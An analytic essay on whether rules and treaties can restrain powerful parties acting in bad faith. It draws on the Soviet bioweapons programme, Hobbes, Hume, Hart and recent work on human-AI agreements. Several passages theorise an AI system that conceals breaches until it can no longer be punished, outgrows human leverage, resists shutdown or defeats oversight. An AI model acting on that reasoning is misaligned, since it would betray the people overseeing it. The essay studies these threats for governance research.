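# The Limits of Governance Frameworks against Powerful Adversaries Acting in Bad Faith

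## The question and the terms it needs

A governance framework is a set of rules with some means of checking whether the parties keep them and of responding when one does not. Arms control treaties and national constitutions are examples, and legal scholars and philosophers have lately begun to design frameworks for relations between humans and advanced AI systems. Many frameworks aim at mutual preservation, meaning that the parties undertake not to destroy, disable or dispossess one another. How well can rules serve that aim when one party never meant to keep its word and can either hide what it does or withstand the others' response? The answer depends heavily on the capabilities we assume that party has. Almost any competent framework gives some protection against a weak cheat, but it is difficult to say what an adversary must be unable to do before a framework can protect anyone from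 it.

### Three cases

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons altogether. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then agreed the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two powers dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated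 programme of its kind.

The treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years when the director of one of the main facilities defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew of the programme, kept denying it. Three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Until mid-1971, American agencies had used a double agent to spread the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Soviet leaders might therefore have thought they were only matching American cheating, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the story had not affected their decision.

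On Sunday 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and explained himself on television. *Peru's President Suspends Constitution and Congress*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that armoured personnel carriers surrounded the opposition-controlled Congress and that his cabinet was to take over legislating. The International Commission of Jurists, in *Jurists criticize coup by Peruvian President* (1992), noted that he acted as commander-in-chief when he put opponents under house arrest and news organisations under military guard. He had the military's backing, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994). He broke the constitution openly, so no inspector was needed to detect the violation, but the legislators and judges who might have responded had no troops. None of these accounts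 shows that Fujimori took office intending to break the constitution, so the case illustrates what he was able to do but not whether he had ever meant to keep to it.

A settlement between humans and a more capable AI system has so far only been proposed. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law humans and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that a long run of small trades makes peace worth more than victory. They do not think the two sides could simply contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue".

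Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a broader social contract between human and digital agents. It would replace the current practice of making AI systems obey by threatening to modify or delete them. She thinks the threat works only while the designers keep an informational and physical advantage over the system, and she expects them to lose it. Her contract therefore has to hold even when humans can no longer compel digital agents to do anything.

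### Terms

An adversary is a party whose aims conflict with the rules and who chooses its actions knowing how others check and enforce those rules. Managers who move cultures out of a laboratory the night before an inspection are adversaries, and they are dangerous partly because they know the inspection schedule. A technician who accidentally spills a culture is not an adversary, even if the spill does great harm. Bad faith is accepting a rule while intending to break it once that becomes advantageous.

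The definition of mutual preservation includes dispossession because a party can lose nearly everything without a war. Humans and AI systems could, for example, promise not to disempower or destroy each other, though Salib and Goldstein think such a pact would be unenforceable. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. An AI system that can outbid humans for land, energy and materials reduces what humans would have in that case. Both sides may then accept a peaceful agreement that leaves the humans worse off than if they had never met the AI system.

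Monitoring means gathering information on what a party does. It is usually called verification when the purpose is to judge whether the party is complying with an agreement. The on-site inspections in the British draft would have been verification, and so are a regulator's tests of an AI system to see whether its developer has kept to an agreed limit.

Enforcement is action that others take against a party after a violation, to stop the violation, undo it or penalise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* describes several forms of enforcement. States have traditionally used self-help, which means acting on their own to enforce their rights. They can also use "outcasting", which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of membership and cooperation. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, as it did in 1990–91 to free Kuwait after Iraq's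 invasion. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and the Soviet Union was one of the five.

For AI systems, the obvious tool is an off-switch, but some experts fear that granting these systems rights would outlaw it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes a way to keep both the rights and the switch by weighing an AI system's rights against human rights and giving it due process, much as courts already do when people's rights conflict. This procedure determines when humans may use the switch, but whether the switch still works on a system that has had time to prepare for it is a separate engineering question.

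Enforcement comes after a violation, so it requires someone who is still able to carry it out. A violation is decisive if it leaves the other parties unable to respond, even if they know about it. A successful war of extermination is the extreme example.

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party has reason to keep it without an outside enforcer. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) apply the term to democracies where everyone with the power to overturn the system, such as a president who has just lost an election, has an incentive not to. This condition is hard to meet, and they estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) studies the same problem in a model society with one sovereign, who controls the government, and two citizens who want to limit his power.

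Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AI systems contest a stock of resources. A war would destroy 20 per cent of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the stock to each side (half of the surviving 80), and neither has reason to upset a division that gives both more than 40, so an even split is self-enforcing. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of victory, war is worth 72 per cent to that side, and an even split is no longer self-enforcing.

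### The argument

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A rule restrains a party that does not value it only if the party expects breaking it to cost more than it gains.
2. That cost depends on whether others detect the violation and whether they punish it.
3. A sufficiently capable party can defeat detection, punishment or both.
4. A party in bad faith has no other reason to comply.

So the rule does not restrain a sufficiently capable party in bad faith.

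Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "or". The deterrent to a calculating party is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so it disappears if either is zero. The Soviet programme kept the chance of discovery low for years. Fujimori acted openly but kept the penalty low, at least on the day. A party can therefore be beyond restraint without being superior in every respect, since it can be bad at hiding if nobody can hurt it.

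Punishment can also fail simply because the party has grown. In Mohseni's model, humans have leverage over an AI system because it still needs things from them and because they can harm it if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures that harm relative to the system's total output. Losing a thousand machines would seriously hurt an owner of five thousand but barely affect an owner of fifty million, so a punishment of fixed size deters the system less as it grows.

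In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) lists three obstacles to sanctioning AI agents. Developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that cost them business. Disabling or destroying an agent with superhuman abilities may become impossible in practice. And even a workable penalty may not deter an agent, because its motives may differ from those of the people and companies for whom lawmakers designed penalties. This third obstacle would remain even if the agent were easy to catch.

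Even if the argument is right, rules still restrain parties that others can watch and punish, which includes most people and many governments. Strong parties don't always break rules, either. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons before a treaty required it to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a country whose AI systems would let it easily overpower others, but which might want to make a credible commitment to leave them alone.

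The premises also leave open whether any existing party is this strong. A single defector undid much of the Soviet concealment, and Fujimori depended on an army that could have refused him. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems however much the two sides' interests conflict, high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate-power systems, of roughly human ability, lie between. They put today's systems in the low-power class because, they argue, GPT-4's owner can turn it off instantly if it misbehaves. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is a weak guide to its successors. Still, under this classification, the argument applies with least dispute to high-power systems. Whether it also applies to weaker ones depends on what "sufficiently capable" means.

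### The objection to each premise

Premise 1 treats the party as what the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes called a "bad man", someone who looks at the law only to learn what consequences he will face. Kolt contrasts this figure with people who take what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". They use rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, and comply without calculating the sanction. Hart's side has wide support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mainstream position in legal philosophy is that law does not require coercion at all. The same entry cites Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all of the time.

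Salib and Goldstein raise a different doubt about premise 1. Sometimes each side would prefer peace if the other chose it too, and the danger is that one of them guesses wrong about what the other will do. A law can then help both sides settle on peace. Even a party with no regard for the law may follow it, because it indicates what everyone else will do.

The objection to premise 2 is that breaking a rule can harm the rule-breaker even if nobody finds out or retaliates. War destroys crops and factories and kills trading partners, and the victor bears part of that loss. An AI system that still relied on human labour and infrastructure would lose output if it let them collapse, even if no court or inspector were involved. On this view, the premise leaves out the losses that do most to keep the peace.

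Critics of premise 3 can ask whether any real party will ever be capable enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that an omnipotent AI system would have no reason to cooperate, and then set out how much power a system would need to ignore the losses from conflict. It would need weapons that were cheap to make and devastating to humans, that left the world's resources intact, and that acted too fast for the losing side to destroy those resources out of spite. Hart offered a reason to doubt that a party could escape detection, since violence between states is hard to hide from public view. Mohseni, whose argument needs a similar premise, assumes that human leverage will decline but allows that it may not, for instance if the economy keeps producing new tasks for humans.

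Premise 4 may define bad faith too severely. A party that would break its word for a large enough gain may still keep it because no such gain is available. Mohseni grants that an AI system able to get everything it wants without touching what humans have would leave them no worse off. The party may also want others it has not yet dealt with to trust it. Or it may be unsure of its own strength, and comply because it cannot tell whether a first attempt at defection would succeed.

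## Rough equality of power as a condition of mutual rules

Parties are roughly equal in power when none of them can subdue the others alone for long. Philosophers explaining why people accept rules at all have often started from this condition. On their account, people refrain from attacking each other partly because almost anyone can seriously harm anyone else. If they are right, a party that became much stronger than the rest would lose one of its main reasons for keeping the rules, and the others would have to rely on whatever reasons it had left.

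Plato wrote down an early version of this idea in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. One of the speakers, Glaucon, suggests that people most want to wrong others and get away with it, and least want to suffer wrongs they cannot avenge. Most are too weak to do the first or prevent the second, so they agree not to wrong each other. He adds that a man with the power to do wrong safely would be mad to make such an agreement. Glaucon doesn't believe this himself, but he argues it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it.

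### Hobbes on equality

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English Civil Wars. In chapter 13, he grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks the differences are too small for anyone to rely on, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel the same threat. He considers minds even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at much the same rate. As further evidence, he says that nearly everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom.

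Hobbes thinks that without a government, this equality leads to a war of everyone against everyone. When two people of similar ability want the same field, each has some hope of getting it, and each has a reason to strike first because the other might. But the same equality means that nobody can win the war for good, which gives everyone a reason to accept peace on equal terms.

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers what would happen without this equality. He explains that people set up governments by consent because none of them could get power over all the rest by force. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give up his natural right to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes makes this point to account for God's authority, and he does not think any human being has such power. Still, it follows that his argument for entering a covenant does not apply to a party that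 nobody could resist.

### The reply to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice. The Foole asks whether breaking a covenant might still be reasonable when it pays. He picks the hardest case, a decisive violation in which the gain leaves the breaker able to ignore both the reproaches and the power of other people. One of the examples is seizing a kingdom.

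Hobbes limits the question to cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power can compel it to. If neither side has done its part and there is no government over them, he does not count their promises as covenants.

1. We should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. If breaking a covenant was likely to destroy him, a lucky escape does not make it reasonable.
2. In a state of war nobody can protect himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates.
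3. Someone who breaks a covenant declares by doing so that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him.
4. People who saw this would refuse to take him in, or would throw him out. He can live among them only through their mistake.
5. He cannot foresee such mistakes or count on them, so he endangers his own life by breaking the covenant and acts against reason.

Hobbes also argues that the Foole who tries to usurp a throne cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

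This advice is fairly sound for a seventeenth-century nobleman, who may win one battle by treachery but will need allies again later. But suppose that the party considering a breach makes its own food, power and weapons, could defeat all the others together, and predicts their behaviour very accurately. It can accept that we should judge actions by what the agent foresaw, because it foresaw that the breach would succeed. The claim that everyone needs confederates is false of this party, which would lose nothing it depends on if it were thrown out of an alliance. It also doesn't need to worry about teaching others to usurp if nobody else can acquire the same strength.

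The claim that a covenant-breaker declares his policy has a different weakness, since other people can learn from a breach only if they discover it. Hobbes knew that a cheat might go unrecognised, but he treats other people's mistakes about the cheat as accidents. A skilled deceiver causes the mistakes it relies on. The Soviet Union did this by placing weapons laboratories under a nominally civilian organisation, and it could rely on the resulting mistakes for years.

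The assumption that the agent is dependent matters more than the assumption that it is fallible. A party that needs nobody can survive expulsion even if it is clumsy, badly informed and open about breaking its covenants. A party that predicts accurately but needs allies and cannot hide its breaches would foresee that a breach would lose it those allies, so it would keep its covenants especially carefully. Among dependent parties, the dangerous ones are those that can deceive reliably enough to keep their allies. The more often such a party cheats, the more reliable its deception must be. If it has a 95 per cent chance of concealing each breach, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of concealing ten out of ten. If the chance for each breach is 99.9 per cent, the chance of concealing all ten is 99 per cent.

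### Hume's weaker creatures

A century after Hobbes, Hume argued in *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. By justice he mainly meant respect for property and promises. He tested the idea by imagining different circumstances and asking whether the rules would still be useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive without asking who owns it. A decent man who falls among ruffians has to seize any sword he can find, because respecting its owner's rights would protect neither him nor anyone else.

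Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us and could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. The creatures would have no property, since they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Our dealings with them would not amount to a society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

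Because the creatures are rational, they could presumably understand a treaty and know when we had broken it, but they could not impose consequences on us for doing so. A little later Hume removes dependence instead, imagining humans who could each survive and reproduce without help. He says such a being would always put itself before every other being, as far as its power allowed, and would be incapable of justice. This being is close to the party with no need of confederates, to whom the reply to the Foole does not apply.

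Hume added the requirement of equality after his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which, as Baier (1980) notes in *Hume on Resentment*, had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. She calls the addition a "modified Hobbesian condition" and thinks the position of women led him to it. The *Treatise* had discussed the special duties of chastity and modesty that convention placed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making the convention.

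Hume discusses women immediately after the imaginary creatures. He observes that men in many nations have denied women all property, and that men acting together have enough bodily force to maintain this, but women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance. This suggests comparing the strength of possible coalitions as well as that of individuals. A group is strong only while its members stay together, which is why Fujimori needed the army's loyalty. The weak have no such chance to divide a single agent, or a group whose members all want the same thing.

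Baier also finds a gap in Hume's reasoning. Children do not make laws, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights, so being too weak to help make a rule does not by itself exclude anyone from its protection. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. Even this more modest claim gives reason to worry to anyone who hopes to survive through an agreement with a much stronger party.

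### Hart's truisms and the inequality of states

H. L. A. Hart turned these ideas into a theory of why legal systems resemble one another. Hart (1961) lists five facts about human beings and their world in *Laws and Morals*, chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law*: people are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, and they have limited altruism, limited resources, and limited understanding and strength of will. Given that people want to survive, these facts explain why every lasting society has some rules against violence, some form of property and some way of making promises binding. Hart calls the facts truisms but stresses that they could have been otherwise. If humans became immune to attack by one another, as some armoured animals nearly are, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

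Hart uses "approximate equality" to mean that no individual can dominate the others for more than a short time without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. This, more than any other fact, shows why people need a system of "mutual forbearance and compromise". People who were immensely stronger than others, or who needed less sleep, might have much to gain from aggression and little from restraint.

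Approximate equality also allows a society to punish. Hart thinks punishment serves to assure people who would obey the law anyway that cheats will not take advantage of them, and that fear of it is not the normal motive for obedience. It works because those who support the law are usually stronger than any likely combination of lawbreakers. If some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, trying to punish them would fail, and would be at least as dangerous as the wrongs it was meant to stop. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Hart expects that several strong men would emerge, each with his own dependants, and sometimes fight each other. They might still accept rules on issues that none of them thought worth fighting over.

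On this view, some rules survive great inequality of power, but the strong decide what those rules cover. A promise not to destroy or dispossess the weak would be among the least secure, because it might one day block something a strong party was willing to fight for.

Hart thinks relations between states illustrate the point without our having to imagine giants or pygmies. For centuries, he says, states have been too unequal for organised sanctions to be possible, and international law has covered only matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open whether atomic weapons, once every state could have them, would correct the imbalance and allow something more like criminal law between states. A small state with such weapons could do terrible damage to a large one, and for Hart's purposes that ability matters more than size.

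In his next chapter, Hart asks whether rules without organised sanctions can be law at all. As Payandeh (2010) explains in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, Hart thinks international law has no such sanctions, even under the United Nations Charter, because of the Security Council veto. But he never equated having an obligation with being likely to suffer for breaking it, so he thinks international law can be law without sanctions. He also thinks states can manage without them better than individuals can. Other countries notice a war and may join in, and its outcome is hard to predict, so states already have strong reasons to avoid one. Official sanctions would add little to this deterrent and would not guarantee that powerful states obeyed.

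These natural deterrents also depend on a kind of equality. The reaction of other countries deters a state only if they are strong enough to affect the result, and uncertainty deters it only if it cannot predict that result. A state that could confidently predict that it would defeat all the others combined would have neither reason to hold back. No state has been in that position, which may be why Hart could rely on the deterrents.

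Payandeh objects that Hart compares international law mostly with private and criminal law, and that international law may have more in common with a state's public law. Constitutional law, for example, is also meant to bind the strongest party. A court has no army of its own, yet many governments obey courts that rule against them. This suggests that rough equality is not strictly necessary for rules to hold. But a government is made up of people who depend on each other's cooperation and can refuse each other's orders, so its strength is less secure than it looks from outside.

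Many unequal systems have also lasted. Hart points out that a society must protect some of its members to survive, but need not protect all of them. Once enough people accept a set of rules, they can use their combined power to hold down another group, even a larger one, as long as that group cannot organise. Slaves were individually about as strong as their owners, but this did not protect them because they lacked the means to act together.

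### Removing one condition at a time

A rule deters a calculating party only if others can discover a breach, respond to it, and take away something the party does not want to lose. Three thought experiments each remove one of these conditions.

In the *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the Ring of Gyges, in which a shepherd serving the king of Lydia finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike.

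The ring lets the shepherd avoid detection, but he can still be killed. He also needs the queen's help, and she could have betrayed him. Once he is king he can take the ring off, because he now commands the people who would have punished him. A party may therefore need to hide only until it is too strong to be punished. Socrates spends most of the *Republic* answering that injustice disorders the soul, so a person is better off being just even if he owns the ring. If Socrates is right, the shepherd has a reason of his own to behave well, but his neighbours gain no new way to restrain him.

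Hume imagines creatures too weak to resist us. We could rob them openly even if they recorded everything we took. Better monitoring would give them more information, but it would not improve their situation unless the records could lead someone stronger to help them or make us feel guilty.

Hart says that angels, who are never tempted to harm anyone, would not need rules requiring restraint, and that such rules would be impossible among devils "prepared to destroy, reckless of the cost to themselves". Humans are somewhere between the two. The devils need not be stronger than their victims or better at hiding. Their neighbours may see them coming and be able to kill them, but cannot deter them, because a threat only works on someone who wants to avoid the threatened harm. Unlike Hume's creatures, who can do nothing, the neighbours can still defend themselves by locking the devils up or destroying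 them first. A party could also come close to being a devil without wanting to die if it had many copies of itself, because it would lose very little if one were destroyed.

### What the weak are owed and what the strong will do

Many philosophers reject the idea that weakness can cancel a claim to justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports two of the best-known objections. Martha Nussbaum objects that Hume's test for membership of society would exclude women, disabled people and animals. Brian Barry argues that if humans met a species with advanced technology, they would be the weaker creatures, and on Hume's view justice would lapse at once, even among humans. It seems doubtful that justice would lapse among humans, since they could still make one another feel their resentment, but the rest of the example is awkward for anyone who has only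 imagined being on the stronger side.

Both objections concern what justifies a rule. A rule against killing infants is justified even though infants cannot retaliate, and most people would think less of someone who obeyed it only from fear of the police. Rough equality of power bears on a separate question, which is why parties keep the rules they have. Hume makes the two questions hard to separate because he derives both the origin of justice and its merit from its usefulness. But we can agree with him that the strong would often ignore the claims of the weak without denying that the weak have those claims. And even if we proved that a much stronger party owes us justice, the proof would protect us only if that party cared about what it owed.

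Hume suggests that the weak must rely on the humanity of the strong. Zagorac finds this better than nothing but insufficient. People can sympathise with almost anyone, but they mostly help those close to them, and even then not reliably. Helping is usually admirable but not something anyone can demand. Gentle treatment also leaves the inequality in place and does not extend to interests of the weak that conflict with those of the strong. The strong also decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac illustrates this with an example from Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. When the inhabitants refuse to leave, the travellers move them by force to another planet where they will live no worse.

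The most serious of these limits for an agreement on mutual preservation is that the kindness ends when interests conflict, which is mainly when the parties need such an agreement.

Justification can affect motive, since someone who becomes convinced that a rule is just will often keep it for that reason. Hart counts a disinterested concern for others among the ordinary reasons people accept a legal system. Barry's and Nussbaum's arguments could therefore matter a great deal to anyone who can influence a party's values before it becomes strong. But a party that has already accepted the rules in bad faith is, by definition, not keeping them because it thinks they are just.

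### Comparable minds

Hobbes compares minds as well as bodies, and Hume's creatures are inferior in both. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, claims that theories of government presuppose a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. On this view, citizens must be able to follow the reasons their rulers give, recognise when a ruler acts arbitrarily and judge whether an authority has served them well. Rost declares an interest as director of an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI under cognitive asymmetries.

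Rost tests the claim along six dimensions. He applies each one first to an existing institution whose members know more than the public they serve, then to an imagined superintelligent AI system with authority over a limited field, such as checking treaty compliance.

| Dimension | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligent authority | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A proprietary risk-scoring tool in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons well enough to judge them | Structural, needs new theory |
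| Accountability | Independent central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations or performance, and it may evade sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on technical progress, but contested |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | It could interfere arbitrarily, even if it never did | Structural, needs new theory |
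| Subsidiarity (deciding matters at the lowest effective level) | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Its mandate keeps growing because it outperforms everyone else | Structural, better design may help |
| Institutional resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on a single system | Structural, better design may help |

Rost argues that the four failures he calls structural would persist in any version of the arrangement. Classifying the legitimacy failure as structural depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if we lack the tools to inspect it, which is an engineering problem, and incomprehensible if humans could not follow it even with full access. Rost thinks we should expect incomprehensibility from a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways humans cannot, but he accepts that if the problem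 were only opacity, the legitimacy failure would be one that technical progress could fix.

Rost's most useful observation is that safeguards can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators with staff economists can still question its governor, check inflation against the target and appoint someone else. But when an institution is far more capable than its overseers, Rost argues, these safeguards all weaken at once, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the institution does. Adding another committee would then achieve little if its members could not understand the evidence either.

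Rost's example of Cincinnatus shows that restraint can depend on the setting. Rome made him dictator in 458 BC for up to six months, but he resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the military crisis. Rost points out that he had only a limited advantage over other Romans and lived in a community that could hold him to its expectations. An AI system might not be in that position. Rost allows that a capable system could still come to endorse correction through its own reasoning, perhaps because it valued human trust.

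The general claim calls for some caution. Rost says that the assumption of comparable minds has gone unexamined because it has always held. This may be true of the twentieth-century theorists he mostly discusses, but Hobbes stated the assumption openly and Hume described what would happen without it. Rost also calls an asymmetry "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the usual safeguards working. This makes it partly true by definition that those safeguards fail under radical asymmetry, and it leaves open how large a gap in ability would make them fail. He answers a related charge, that theories built around democratic accountability were bound to reject such an authority, by showing that the same six tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair reply, but it does not establish how large the gap must be.

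The paper's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. Rost studies one AI system that holds public authority, and says that several systems checking one another might do better, particularly on resilience and non-domination. He also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, since he thinks the question of how to govern through it would otherwise be moot. Even a well-meaning authority would therefore produce the failures he finds. He does not study a hostile AI system that has merely signed an agreement with humans. Human inspectors would find it just as difficult to judge what such a system was doing, and it would have every reason to make their work harder.

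## What bad faith is and why a good record does not rule it out

International law already forbids bad faith. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it "in good faith". But a government that signs a disarmament treaty intending to cheat will respect Article 26 no more than it respects the treaty. Other governments can cite the article when they condemn a violation they have already found, but it does not help them detect cheating.

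### Intention at the moment of acceptance

Lawyers use the term "bad faith" broadly, and Pozen (2016), in *Constitutional Bad Faith*, finds no single element common to all its uses. In the classic cases, one person deceives another, like a trespasser who pretends not to know where the boundary runs. But a contractor who slacks off or evades the spirit of a bargain can also be in bad faith without lying to anyone. Pozen does insist that bad faith always requires more than a failure to comply.

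In the kind of bad faith that threatens an agreement on mutual preservation, a party already intends to cheat when it accepts the rule. The other parties take its acceptance as a sign that it will comply, so it deceives them by accepting. Unlike Hart's devils, who would attack however much they harmed themselves, such a party waits until it is likely to succeed. People who see only its conduct can easily confuse bad faith with several other things.

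The party may be unable to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as it required. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

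A party may also honestly read the rule differently. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles required each side to place its early-warning radars along the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and a lawyer could have argued either way about whether that was still the edge.

Some parties refuse openly. When members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade in 1989, five African countries entered formal reservations, as the treaty allowed, so everyone knew they did not accept the ban.

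A change of mind is harder to deal with. A government may sign sincerely and decide ten years later, perhaps under new leaders, to cheat in secret. It is then as dangerous as one that was insincere from the start, but even perfect scrutiny at the signing would have found nothing wrong.

Pozen also discusses a kind of bad faith described by the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, in which people lie to themselves. One example is a patriot who bends the standards of evidence to keep believing that his government is uniquely virtuous. Officials who had persuaded themselves in this way that a weapons laboratory was purely defensive would sincerely deny any violation, and an investigator looking for signs of lying would see none.

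Holmes's calculating "bad man" is not necessarily in bad faith either. *The Path of the Law* (Holmes, 1897) explains that, to this man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him pay or send him to prison. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax on the same act, and he takes the duty to keep a contract to mean only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes recommended this viewpoint as a way of studying law and did not mean it cynically. If everyone understands contracts this way, a man who breaks one and pays the damages has deceived nobody, because he had in effect promised either to perform or to pay.

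A promise not to destroy the other party cannot work this way because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, nobody would be left to sue. A bad man who makes that promise while expecting to be able to break it safely one day is acting in bad faith.

### Biopreparat

Governments seldom leave evidence of what they intended when they signed a treaty, so the Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful case. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union signed at once and became one of the three governments responsible for keeping the official text, although its leaders had already approved the expansion of their own programme. Pozen mentions a colleague's example of a husband who commits adultery the day after his wedding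 and so can hardly have meant his vows. The Soviet case is even clearer because the decision to expand came before the promise.

Soon after the signing, the government set up Biopreparat. Its civilian cover was partly true, since it did make vaccines and other medical products. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

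In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and more than sixty people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument continued for years. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

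Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Before Pasechnik arrived, other governments suspected an offensive programme but could not prove it. A country's record of compliance includes only the violations that others have established, so a country that successfully hides its violations can look much like one that has complied.

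### Two schools on why states break treaties

Chayes and Chayes think states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments' limited ability to carry out what they promised, and to the time that large social and economic changes take. They accept some exceptions, including states that joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them.

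They do not claim to have measured any of this. They ask, for instance, how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, which they defend as useful to people who want to improve compliance. The right response to a breach, on this assumption, is usually to clarify the rule, provide money or expertise, make conduct easier to see, and keep asking the offender to explain itself.

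Their best example is the radar the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk. It stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia, which the 1972 missile defence treaty did not allow for an early-warning radar. The Soviet government claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. After years of American pressure, it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout.

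Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this the managerial school and accept its finding that compliance is generally good, but object to what it infers from that finding. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes few mistakes even though its rehearsals have been cut by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music. Similarly, states may choose to sign treaties that require little of them.

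Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier punishment to hold. In their model of two countries that would otherwise set tariffs of 100 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

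The history of arms control gives them some support. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They concede that three later agreements made deep cuts with little enforcement. But they add that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without those agreements.

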